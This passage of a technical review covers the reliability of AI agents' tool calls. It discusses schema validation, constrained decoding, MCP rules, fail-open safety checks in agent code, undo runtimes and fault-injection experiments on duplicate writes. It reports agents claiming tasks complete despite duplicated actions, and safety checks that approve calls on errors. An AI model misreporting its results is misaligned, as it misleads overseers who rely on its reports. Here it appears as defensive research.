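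The case for repairing, or at least tolerating, faulty messages goes back to the early Internet. In his 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, Jon Postel wrote that a program should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, point out that Postel acknowledged in the preceding sentence that people might interpret the specification differently. He was advising programmers who had to make independently written programs work together while the rules were still unclear. Many engineers credit his advice with the Internet's success.

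Security researchers objected that a tolerant receiver accepts messages that nobody has defined. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) draws on language-theoretic security, which treats the set of valid messages as a formal language with a grammar. It argues that a program should check that a whole message belongs to that language before acting on any part of it. If tolerance is instead scattered through the code, each program accepts its own unwritten language, and an attacker can look for messages that two programs read differently. Testing can't rule out such differences. For the class of grammars that describes most programming languages, no algorithm can always decide whether two grammars define the same language. The practical advice is to keep the format simple enough that an algorithm can decide this.

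In RFC 9413, an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi object that tolerating mistakes entrenches them over time. When receivers accept a mistake, senders never discover it, and it spreads until every new program has to accept it too. For example, some servers for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. The message was valid, but so many servers had this fault that client developers had to avoid ending it that way. Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable outcomes, one in which most programs are strict and new ones must fix their errors before anything works, and another in which most are lenient and new ones must be lenient too.

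This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default, applied to message formats. The argument depends on someone being able to fix the sender, and Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to systems whose owners can update them. The Board's approval of the document was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that its advice applies in every situation.

Their own example of BGP shows how strictness can do harm. Networks use BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and they often pass on information from other networks without checking it. The original rule required a network to reset the whole connection with a neighbour after one invalid update. Many operators instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard made that the rule for many such errors, so the faulty route is still rejected but the valid ones are kept. A pump gate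 should likewise refuse only the bad request and keep the agent's connection open.

Version changes are the other regular problem with strict validation. Suppose the manufacturer adds an optional field, `rate_ml_s`, for the dispensing speed. Every gate with the old closed schema will reject requests that use it. The laboratory can update its gates before its agents, but a manufacturer with thousands of customers can't choose the order. Thomson and Schinazi recommend writing the rules for extensions into the protocol at the start, so that new fields are expected.

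MCP validates some fields strictly. Each request must carry the protocol's version number, and the server must reject a request without it. The 2026 version added a field to replies that gives the type of result. Clients must treat an unknown type as invalid, but if the field is absent they must assume "complete", because older servers don't send it. Specifying this default is better than leaving each client to choose its own. But if a new server omits the field by mistake, clients will treat its result as complete even when it isn't.

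The old argument for leniency is weak for a pump, because a laboratory usually controls both the agent and the gate, and it can't take back a dose given in response to a misinterpreted request. The argument is stronger for a public service whose owner can't reach the people who wrote the clients, or for a web page, where a reader can see that something looks odd and carry on.

### Making the model write valid requests

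Developers can also prevent most malformed requests at the source. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. In constrained decoding, the software first translates the schema into a set of rules for what may come next. It then gives every forbidden token a probability of zero and scales up the rest:

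p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all allowed tokens u), if t is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

For example, only a number can follow `"vessel":`, so the software masks every token that can't begin a number. If generation finishes, the output follows the rules.

A valid number can still be a bad guess. Suppose the conversation never mentioned a vessel, and the model assigns 60% to `null`, meaning no value, 3% to 7, 1% to 8, and 36% to other tokens. If the schema allows only 7 and 8, masking removes everything else and rescales their probabilities to 75% and 25%. Vessel 7 now looks like a confident choice, although the most likely output without the mask was `null`. Designers should give the model a valid way to leave the question open, such as a second tool that asks the chemist which vessel to use.

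OpenAI added constrained decoding to its API in August 2024, as a strict mode for tool calls and other structured output. By its own evaluation, its new model then followed complex schemas in 100% of cases, compared with under 40% for a model from the year before. But the first release supported only part of JSON Schema. It didn't enforce minimum and maximum values, so a request for 500 ml would have passed even if the schema set a lower maximum. In 2025, Geng and colleagues' JSONSchemaBench compared constrained-decoding tools on about 10,000 schemas from real use and found that the best tool supported roughly twice as many as the worst. Software that offers "valid JSON" may therefore not enforce every rule in a schema.

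Researchers disagree about whether constraining a model's output format makes its answers worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues found that format restrictions lowered models' accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally did more harm, although some classification tasks improved. Critics replied that the prompts with and without format restrictions weren't equally good. Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding improved results on similar reasoning tasks by up to 4%. The disagreement probably comes partly from whether the format leaves room for reasoning, since a schema that requires the answer first gives the model no space to work it out. For tool calls, a developer can avoid most of the dispute by letting the model reason in free text and constraining only the final request.

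The validator is still necessary because a program can send requests to the gate without the constraint, a length limit can cut off a request halfway, and the request for vessel 8 satisfies every rule that a mask can enforce.

### What MCP requires

On 3 September 2026, Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, described the version dated 28 July as the latest. Its specification distinguishes what a program must do from what it should do:

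| Duty | Who | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Check all tool inputs | Server | Must |
| Control access and limit the rate of calls | Server | Must |
| Reject a request that lacks the protocol version | Server | Must |
| Avoid fetching parts of a schema from the network automatically | Both | Must |
| Limit the depth of schemas or the time spent checking them | Both | Should |
| Close the schema of a tool that takes no arguments | Server | Recommended |
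| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | Should |

The first duty depends heavily on the schema. The specification recommends `additionalProperties: false` only for tools without arguments, and its example tools with arguments, such as a weather lookup, have open schemas. A server could use an open schema for a tool that controls a pump, check every input against it, and still ignore an undeclared `dry_run` argument. The writer of a tool that changes anything should close the schema even if the protocol doesn't require it.

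A server can also attach four hints, called annotations, to each tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. According to a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026), a client should assume that a tool without annotations makes destructive changes, can't safely be repeated and interacts with the outside world. This default is fail-closed, but the post adds that many servers supply no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

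The hints are unverified claims by the server, and under the protocol clients are to distrust them unless they trust the server. If a pump's hint mistakenly marks repeat calls as safe, an agent that retries after a timeout could cause the pump to deliver 100 ml. The post recommends enforcing guarantees through controls that don't depend on hints, such as network restrictions. A client can reasonably add a confirmation step because of a hint, but removing one requires more trust than most servers warrant.

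### What 496 call sites check

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems with 13.4 million lines of code. A call site is a place where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. About 48% of the model outputs either determined what the program did next or ran as code, and in 73% of those cases no person saw the output first.

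Reading code shows only the checks that exist, so to find missing ones, Weng and colleagues needed a list of the checks each call site should have, written without looking at the ones it had. They divided the work among four AI agents. The first read the code and described what the call had to achieve, but not how. The second saw only that description and listed the constraints the call needed, giving for each a failure that would occur without it. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints it enforced. The fourth compared the two lists. Three of the authors reviewed the work at every step, making 17,428 judgements, and mostly agreed with one another.

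The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. They covered 39% only partly, for example on some paths through the code but not others, and left out another 15% entirely. The code permitted what the constraint forbade in 5% of cases and applied the constraint too late or too weakly in the remaining 4%. Although 82% of call sites had checks in code both before and after the call, only 26 of the 492 that the team could score (5.3%) met every expected constraint.

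That last figure mostly follows from the 63%. A typical call site had about four expected constraints. If programs met each one 37% of the time, independently of the others, only about 2% of such sites would meet all four. The 63% is more informative, but it depends on what the second agent considered necessary, and another team might have drawn up a shorter list. The reviewers who judged this list couldn't see the code, so they are less likely to have tailored it to the flaws, but they also helped write the study.

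Most programs checked the form of a reply more carefully than its meaning. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extracted or tidied up a usable part of the reply and 479 that handled errors or retried, but only 114 that compared a value with a permitted list or range. Only 59 requested structured output from the model. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to begin its answer with "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the reply is "no" in lower case.

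Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check with a similar fault. A model judges each proposed tool call against a security policy and should reply with whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. The function that runs the check has six ways to return a result, and five of them allow the call. It allows the call if the model's reply is empty, if the code can't parse the reply, or if the request to the model fails. Two later guards are meant to refuse the call when a checker crashes, but they don't trigger because the function has already turned the crash into an ordinary approval. The US defence guideline warns about this error-handler mistake.

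The policy engine in Skyvern, a tool that operates web browsers, correctly denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision.

Reading code can't establish whether these failures do harm. A later check may stop the bad value, the faulty code may never run, or the model may never produce the reply that the code mishandles. Weng and colleagues reviewed all 1,697 unmet constraints by hand and set aside 83%, including many whose failure couldn't change anything the program did. The rest led them to 60 exploitable weaknesses, of which they could trigger 38, 36 with a real model. But they used one substitute model instead of the one each system normally runs, and tried up to ten phrasings of each attack, so the result shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often users encounter them.

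For 15 of the 22 weaknesses that the researchers couldn't trigger, the model refused to produce the harmful value or a filter in the service running the model blocked it. The program had no defence of its own, so an operator who switches to a different model may lose that protection without changing any code. Refusals don't always help. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs part of a model's reply as Python whenever the reply contains a certain marker. In one test, the model refused an attack but mentioned the marker while explaining why, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

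Weng and colleagues then wrote the smallest patch they could for each of the 38 weaknesses. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines, stopped every original attack, and completely closed 23 of the weaknesses. Some of the other 15 remained partly open because closing them would require judging what a message means. The pump's schema has the same limit when the request names vessel 8.

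## Prototype systems that hold back or undo effects

A request that names vessel 8 instead of vessel 7 can pass every check on its form, and the mistake may not be noticed until a few steps later. By then it is too late to refuse the request, but the system can still help if it has held back the effect or has a way to undo it. Researchers have built several prototypes that do this for AI agents, and most of them start from an idea that two database researchers published in 1987.

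### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem designed the saga to run tasks lasting hours without locking a database's records the whole time. A saga splits a long task into steps T1 to Tn, each a short transaction that commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes. For every step except the last, the programmer also writes a compensation (C1 for T1, and so on), a transaction that can later make up for the step. If T4 fails, the system runs C3, C2 and C1, in that order.

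A saga for the pump might look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Reserve 50 ml in the stock ledger | Release the reservation |
| T2 | Open an entry in the record of batch 112 | Mark the entry as cancelled |
| T3 | Dispense 50 ml into vessel 7 | Discard the contents of vessel 7 |
| T4 | Book a slot on the analyser | None needed |

If the analyser has no free slot, the saga throws away the vessel, including whatever it held before the dose. It then releases the reservation, so the ledger lists as available 50 ml of reagent that is now in the waste bottle. The records are wrong even though every compensation ran correctly, because C1 is only valid if nobody has used the liquid.

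Booking the analyser before dispensing would be better, because the step that is hardest to compensate for would then come last. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed forward recovery, in which the system keeps trying to finish instead of backing out. Once the reagent is in the vessel, booking a slot for tomorrow wastes much less than discarding the batch.

A database rollback removes changes that no other transaction has used. The steps of a saga are visible as soon as they commit, so other programs may act on them. If a purchasing program reads the ledger after T1 and orders another bottle, releasing the reservation corrects the stock figure but doesn't cancel the order. A compensation should also add 50 ml to the current stock instead of restoring the old total, since another agent may have taken 100 ml in the meantime.

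Compensations can also fail, for example when a drain valve sticks or a hotel's cancellation service is down. Some effects have no compensation, such as an email that somebody has read. A compensation is also a new action, so a fail-closed gate will block it if the agent's permission has expired since the original step. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a further effect that needs its own authority and must be accounted for separately. They point out that a refund for a duplicate purchase doesn't show that the agent stayed within its budget.

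### Early undo systems for agents

GoEX, which Shishir Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets a person review a language model's action after it has run. It undoes the action if the tool allows this and otherwise tries to limit the damage. SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng (2025), applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out and adds checks on the plans. STRATUS, also from 2025, is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services and undo any repair that makes the service worse.

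Undo is still rare in research on agents that keep memories and other records between tasks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, classified 435 works. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 exposed any rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The 435 include surveys and benchmarks, which wouldn't be expected to contain a rollback mechanism, and Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates. But they ran several searches specifically for work on rollback, so the low number probably isn't due to a careless search.

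### Effect classes in Atomix

Atomix, the runtime by Mohammadi and colleagues, compensates for some effects and holds others back. It reaches each tool through an adapter, a short piece of code that lists the resources a call reads or changes, supplies an idempotency key and assigns the effect to a class:

| Class | Examples | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
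| Reversible | Database writes, refundable bookings | The tool runs at once | The effect stands | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Changes to local files or memory | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Emails, transfers, physical actions | Atomix stores the call | The tool runs | Atomix discards it |

For the last two classes, Atomix itself writes the acknowledgement the agent gets, because the tool hasn't run. A pump stroke is a physical action, so the agent would learn that its dose was queued while vessel 7 was still empty.

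### Sealing and the frontier

Atomix groups related calls into a transaction. When every call has returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agents) seals the transaction. If a call then tries to add another read or effect, Atomix aborts the whole transaction. Without the seal, Atomix might email a confirmation while the agent was still changing the booking.

Another agent may also be working on the same booking. Atomix therefore gives each piece of work an epoch, a number that only goes up, and keeps a frontier for each resource. The orchestrator moves a resource's frontier to epoch e only after every transaction that touches the resource and has an earlier epoch has finished. Let R(T) be the resources that transaction T read or changed, and e(T) the highest epoch among those reads and effects. T may commit only when:

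frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

If one agent's change to a hotel booking has epoch 11 and another's has epoch 14, the later transaction has to wait until the earlier one commits or aborts. A transaction about a different hotel can go ahead. If the earlier transaction commits, the booking's version number goes up. Atomix then detects that the later agent planned from an old version, aborts its transaction and tries again. This check extends a database's conditional write to everything the agent read.

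The rule depends on the orchestrator moving the frontier at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues made it move the frontier too early, transactions committed out of order in all 200 runs. When it never moved the frontier, all 200 runs stalled. An agent that hangs can therefore block every other agent that needs the same resource until the orchestrator stops waiting for it.

### A booking that fails

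In full, the paper's travel example runs as follows:

1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. These are reversible, so the reservations run at once and the agent gets the real confirmations.
2. The agent asks to email the traveller. Atomix stores the email and returns an acknowledgement that it is in the queue.
3. The orchestrator seals the transaction.
4. Atomix checks the frontiers and the version numbers, and runs any further check the operator has installed.
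5. Atomix commits, which makes the reservations final and sends the email.

If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order of dependence and discards any queued email, so the traveller isn't emailed about a trip that wasn't booked. But the hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and another customer may have found it full before the cancellation.

Atomix marks an aborted effect as clean if the compensation worked, and as leaked if an irreversible effect happened before the abort. It uses "unresolved" for a compensation that failed, a missing compensation, or a leftover cost like the hotel's fee, and reports these cases to an operator. The labels let somebody find leftover effects but don't remove them. When Mohammadi and colleagues switched off the labelling in a test with frequent compensation failures, Atomix wrongly reported 36 of 600 transactions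 as clean. It made no such mistakes with the labelling on.

### How well Atomix recovers

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues made a fixed share of the agent's tool calls fail during retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A run counted as a clean success if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unresolved effects. They compared Atomix with their own versions of seven other methods. One of these, checkpoint replay, restores a saved copy of the workflow after a fault and continues from there.

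| Method | No faults (10 runs) | 10% of calls fail (30 runs) | 30% of calls fail (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

The four methods not shown scored between 3% and 7% at the highest fault rate. Atomix did better with some faults than with none, which shows how much chance affects samples this small. The 95% confidence interval for its 57% runs from 37% to 75%. Its lead over sagas, 17 successes to 2, is too large to be luck, but it beat checkpoint replay by only one run. In a longer comparison with 114 runs each and 10% of calls failing, Atomix succeeded in 59% and checkpoint replay in 54%, which is still a statistical tie.

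How much Atomix helps also depends on the pattern and type of faults. In a real outage, several calls in a row often fail. When the injected faults came in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded in 20 of 30 runs and the unprotected agent in 18. Atomix helps most when a tool acts but its reply gets lost. When all the faults were of this kind, at a 10% rate, Atomix succeeded in 63% of runs and the unprotected agent in 30%.

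Checkpoint replay does much worse with irreversible effects, because it can send an email again when it repeats a step. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues had each method handle 500 emails from transactions that later aborted. Atomix sent none of them, checkpoint replay sent 200, sagas sent 400, and the unprotected agent sent all 500. Every method delivered all 500 emails from transactions that committed, so Atomix blocked only the emails from aborted transactions.

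The paper gives 0.74% as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for Atomix's leak rate. That figure overstates how much the experiment measured. The 500 emails came from 100 trials of each of five causes of abort, such as a timeout or a failed tool. For each cause, each method either always leaked or never did. The experiment therefore amounts to five yes-or-no tests of the program's logic, and the interval doesn't apply to any other cause.

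### A wrong label lets the effect out

Atomix's guarantees assume that every call goes through an adapter and that the adapter describes it correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced one kind of adapter error at a time, with 200 trials of each:

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists too many resources | No violations, but other work may wait |
| Lists too few resources | 66 violations of the data's rules |
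| Assigns the wrong effect class | 17 leaked irreversible effects |
| Has no compensation | 35 leaked effects, with an alert |

Only the first error fails closed. Some syringe pumps can draw liquid back in, so a programmer might label dispensing as reversible. Atomix would then run it immediately, although drawing 50 ml back out of vessel 7 wouldn't separate the reagent from the mixture. A laboratory should make irreversible the default class, so that an unclassified tool waits for the commit.

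Even with correct labels, Atomix can't detect on its own whether an action makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 semantically invalid transactions, then rejected all 22 after the researchers installed a check for them. For the request that names vessel 8, holding back the dose leaves time for such a check, but someone still has to supply it.

### Evidence from several steps

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that checks the task as a whole. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to the team. Each step is normal for this work, but the key may pass from the summary into the message. A filter that checks only the message can miss the key, especially if the agent has rephrased or encoded it.

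Cordon records which earlier results went into each later one. It holds outgoing messages in an outbox and applies file changes to a private copy of the workspace, called shadow state. At the end of the task, it uses the record to trace an outgoing message back to its source, such as a log file. Chen and colleagues chose this design because a check can't distinguish a harmful task from a harmless one if it receives the same information about both, just as a recovery program can't determine from a log whether a physical action, such as moving a plunger, took place.

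The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks covering five kinds of risk, such as deleting many files at once or sending out a secret. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45, and Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. Imitations of nine kinds of existing defence stopped the effect in 14 tasks, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Each kind faced only five tasks, and an operator would normally combine several, so these results don't show how well a sensible combination would do. The researchers also chose the risks, built the tasks and set Cordon's rules, which makes its perfect score less surprising.

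When Cordon asked for approval and always got it, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. A busy supervisor would probably take longer to answer.

The rollback test is more convincing because it compares Cordon with a tool that programmers already use. Chen and colleagues ran five scripted failures three times each, undid the damage and checked whether the task could continue. With Cordon, it could continue in all 15 runs, and rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds. The ordinary restore command in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, and no task could continue. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 runs but didn't restore changed file permissions. The test covered only files on one computer. When Cordon can't observe a plugin's effects, it either blocks the call or records that the agent has gone outside the protected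 area.

### Comparing the result with the approval

Cordon evaluates how an effect came about. A database can also add effects that the agent never requested. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database contains a trigger, a small program that runs automatically when a record changes, and the trigger also creates a notification. The agent sends the right command and the database reports success, but it now contains a change that nobody approved.

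The EffectMatch runtime starts with a list of changes that the user or application has approved. Before running the command, it checks that the command has no unmonitored way to change anything, such as a connection to another database. It then runs the command inside an open database transaction, collects the changes and compares them with the approved list. It commits the transaction if the two match, and rolls it back if they differ or if it can't confirm that it has collected every change.

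No check before execution could replace the comparison made afterward. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same information available beforehand, but one had a hidden harmful effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the approver, allowed 8 of the clean tasks and withheld approval from 30 of the harmful ones. Those 38 correct decisions out of 76 are the most any approver could reach with that information, because it has to treat both tasks in a pair alike. A comparison after execution can get all 76 right.

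The best evidence for EffectMatch comes from 12 business tasks whose approved changes the researchers worked out beforehand from the request and the business rules. EffectMatch committed all 36 clean runs and rejected all 117 runs that ended in a wrong result. It also discarded fewer correct runs than a simple rule that undoes everything after an error message. When the researchers repeated a write on purpose, 27 of 36 runs still ended in the approved state. EffectMatch committed all 27, while the simple rule blocked 12 of them and accepted the nine runs that ended in a wrong state.

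A larger test on 206 tasks gave equally clean results, but its list of approved changes came from a saved successful run. A user with a new request has no such list, so somebody has to write down every permitted change before the agent starts. That is feasible for a routine invoice but much harder for an open-ended task.

EffectMatch can reject a mismatch in advance only if the system it protects can hold a change for inspection. For other services, such as the pump, it constrains the request, reads back the result and blocks dependent steps if the result is wrong. If a scale shows 35 ml where the approval specified 50, EffectMatch could stop the agent from starting the reaction, but it couldn't undo the pumping.

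### Keeping uncertain effects charged

When nobody can check whether an effect happened, the system must still decide how to count it. Suppose two agents may each dispense one dose into a vessel, for a total of two. The first agent sends its request but gets no reply. After a timeout, the controller assumes the dose failed and transfers the permission to the second agent, which has already dispensed its own dose and now dispenses another. The first agent's request then arrives late, and the vessel gets a third dose.

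This is why Zhu and Wang oppose refunds after a timeout. In their ledger, every unit of the budget is always in exactly one place:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

The first agent's dose moves from reserved to quarantined before the request goes out, and it stays quarantined if the request times out. A receipt from the pump moves the dose to committed. The dose becomes available again only if the pump certifies that the request never ran and that the pump will refuse it if it arrives later. If neither the receipt nor this certification arrives, the laboratory can forfeit the dose, which means treating it as spent.

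This bookkeeping fails closed, so it wastes some of the budget. If the network loses 1% of requests on the way to a pump that can't issue such certificates, about 1% of the doses are forfeited without being dispensed. That loss is worthwhile for a toxic reagent but may not be for cheap web searches.

Zhu and Wang prove that the agents can't exceed the total if nine assumptions hold. Two of these are that no agent can reach the pump by another route and that the pump never charges more than the amount reserved. They also checked a limited model by computer and crashed a small two-process test program at chosen moments, but they have no results from a working deployment.

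### Tests that the builders wrote

The teams that built these prototypes also designed the tests and usually wrote their own versions of the competing methods. Their choices can decide the outcome. In Mohammadi and colleagues' test with 500 emails, the researchers connected Try-Confirm-Cancel to the email tool, and neither it nor Atomix leaked any. In another of their experiments, they connected Try-Confirm-Cancel only to the database, and it leaked an email for every plan that the agent tried and then dropped.

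Such tests are better at showing which part of a system is responsible for its results. When Zhang and colleagues switched off only the comparison between approved and actual changes, EffectMatch committed all 117 wrong results that it had previously rejected. Findings that go against a builder's interest, such as Atomix's tie with checkpoint replay and the leaks from wrong labels, are also fairly trustworthy.

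But none of these results gives a failure rate for ordinary use, which depends on how often tools fail and how often programmers describe them wrongly. A more useful test would be to have outside programmers write adapters for tools the Atomix team had never seen, and to count the wrong labels.

### When the agent needs a real result

Holding an effect back causes a problem if the agent needs the result to continue. Suppose an agent adds acid to vessel 7, reads the pH and decides whether to add more. If the dose is still in Atomix's queue, the reading hasn't changed. The agent may conclude that the acid had no effect and queue another dose, and both doses will run at the commit.

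The operator can end the transaction after each dose, so that the acid flows before the agent takes a reading. A titration with ten doses then becomes ten transactions, each final once committed. If the agent discovers at the tenth dose that it has the wrong vessel, it cannot undo the first nine.

With files and databases, an agent can see its own changes before anyone else does. Cordon allows this by having the agent read from a shadow copy. A refundable booking also works well, because the agent gets a real confirmation and can still cancel. A chemical mixture can't be shadow-copied or undone. A simulation could predict its pH, but the agent would then be relying on a prediction rather than a measurement.

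The published measurements mostly miss this drawback. Atomix's own code adds about 8 microseconds to a step, compared with 50 milliseconds or more for a typical tool call. The added time doesn't include extra steps or wrong decisions by an agent working from an acknowledgement. Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring these effects by comparing success on ordinary tasks. The agent solved 90% of a set of τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It solved all of the tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises, either way. The tasks in both sets mostly involve records and files, where a private copy is enough, so they are a poor guide to work that depends on a reply from outside.

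For the pump, the acknowledgement should state that no liquid has moved. The harness should also refuse to give the agent a pH reading from vessel 7 while a dose for that vessel is waiting, because the agent could mistake the reading for the result of the dose.

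## Fault-injection experiments on agents' tool calls

While Atomix holds a dose in its queue, it can correctly report to the agent that no liquid has moved. After a timeout, nobody on the agent's side knows whether liquid has moved, but the agent still has to choose its next step. Four preprints from the autumn of 2026 describe experiments that deliberately create this situation and record what the agents, or the programs around them, do next.

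### Breaking one call

To inject a fault, researchers replace the real services with simulated ones and make a single call fail at a chosen point. With the pump, they could drop the request before it arrives, hold it in a queue until the agent has stopped waiting, stop the plunger at 20 ml, or let the stroke finish and drop the confirmation. The agent sees the same timeout in all four cases. The simulated pump records every stroke in a ledger that the agent can't read, and the researchers compare this ledger with the task and with the agent's own report.

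A test that checks only the final state can miss a duplicate. If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the balance ends up correct, but the ledger still contains two charges.

The timeout must also not reveal whether the action ran. In LIMBO, the test environment that accompanies Li's proofs, the error message is byte-identical in both cases. Li checked for other hints by comparing agents' first moves in pairs of runs that differed only in whether the action had run. The moves matched in 87% of those pairs and in 82% of pairs where even that was the same, so the agents evidently couldn't tell.

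### Nine models and twelve faults

LIMBO simulates six services: social media posting, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. An agent gets an ordinary office task, such as billing three customers and notifying the finance department, and is told to do everything exactly once. Li ran nine models from five providers, some of them in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) as well as a minimal one. The experiments covered twelve kinds of fault and 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at one task.

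The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent's write took effect more than once. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its tests.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action ran, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action ran, but the service returned a server error | 8% | 47% |
| The action ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | about 70% |
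| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models do well in the first row because they nearly always check before they retry. Checking fails in the third row because the original request doesn't arrive until after the retry, so the check finds nothing.

Agents that waited before resending did no better, and the write ran twice in all 123 episodes where the agent waited at least a minute. Almost all of these agents waited as long as the documentation said a slow search index needed to catch up, but that delay is unrelated to how long a request can spend in transit. Duplicates occurred in 1% of the 84 episodes where the agent never resent the request.

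Double delivery causes no error for the agent to react to, and all eight models scored 74% or 75%. This suggests the score mainly measures how many of LIMBO's services would accept a repeated request. With a different mix of services, the same models would have scored differently.

### Why the contract mattered more than the model

A tool's contract covers whether the service accepts idempotency keys, whether anyone can read back the result, and how long a new result takes to show up. Li estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the contract, the choice of model, and the type of fault.

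| Faults | Share due to the model | Share due to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate check can settle what happened | 53% | 30% |
| An immediate check can't settle it | 8% | 81% |

In the first group, an agent can find the information it needs by looking for it, so a more careful model does better. In the second group, the agent needs to know whether another copy of the request will still run, but nothing it can read reveals this, so a better model has no more information to reason from than a worse one. The outcome depends on whether the service discards the extra copy. Li's proof predicts this result, and the experiment measures how often today's agents fail this way.

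Li separated the two groups only after planning the study, so the split is worth testing again on other services. The original analysis pooled them and put the figures at 36% for the contract and 9% for the model.

Being able to check a write can even do harm. Frontier models duplicated 28% of the unprotected writes that they could read back reliably and 31% of those where the reading lagged, but only 13% of those they couldn't read back at all. They trusted the check when they had one, and otherwise usually called a simulated human operator, who looked up what had happened. Duplicates also rose from 22% to 34% when Li removed every mention of delays and consistency from the tool descriptions, so the description of a slow scale should state how slow it is.

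### Keys, waiting and retries

To isolate the effect of keys, Li gave four of the models a version of LIMBO in which every write accepted a key. This cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, as mentioned earlier. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being prompted.

None of the 432 retries of late requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from 56 retries whose first attempt had carried no key, and from two where the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Neither mistake can happen if the harness, not the model, controls the key.

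Li also measured how well waiting works. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking completed the task exactly once in 99% of episodes, while one that waited 60 seconds did so in 43%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that waited an hour did so in only 84%, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. When the harness attached keys, 94% of episodes succeeded in a minute and a half.

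Some common safeguards had little effect or made results worse. Many software libraries automatically resend failed requests, which cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50% because the duplicate already existed before the model saw any error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that a wrapper that checks before each retry significantly reduced duplicates in every setting, though Li notes that the study covered one model and two tasks. Li's own version of the wrapper left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77% and raised the weakest of the four models only from 59% to 62%, probably because strong models already check for themselves and neither the model nor the wrapper can detect a request in transit.

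One model, GPT-6 Sol, did worse with a more elaborate guard, which added a note that verification would precede any retry. With the note, the model called the operator in 3% of late-request episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%. Harness designers should therefore avoid promising a check that can't detect the problem.

An agent's final report usually doesn't reveal these errors. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Somebody has to compare the agent's record with the service's, even when the report looks fine.

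The published rates also understate how often agents would duplicate actions in ordinary use, because the prompt told them to do everything exactly once, and people seldom give that instruction. When Li removed it, duplicates on the faults that a check can settle rose from 12% to 22%, mostly among the weaker models.

### Suppressing duplicates and recovering

Keys prevent a second dose, but after a crash the laboratory also needs to know whether the first one happened. Xu (2026) measured the two separately in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a November preprint about the program between a language model and its tools.

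Xu recorded 96 model responses once and replayed them, so that every configuration received the same requests. The requests could add an alert to a small database, update a ticket, or change a case's status if the case had the expected status beforehand. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, covering ten classes of fault, including expired permissions, crashes at several points and lost responses.

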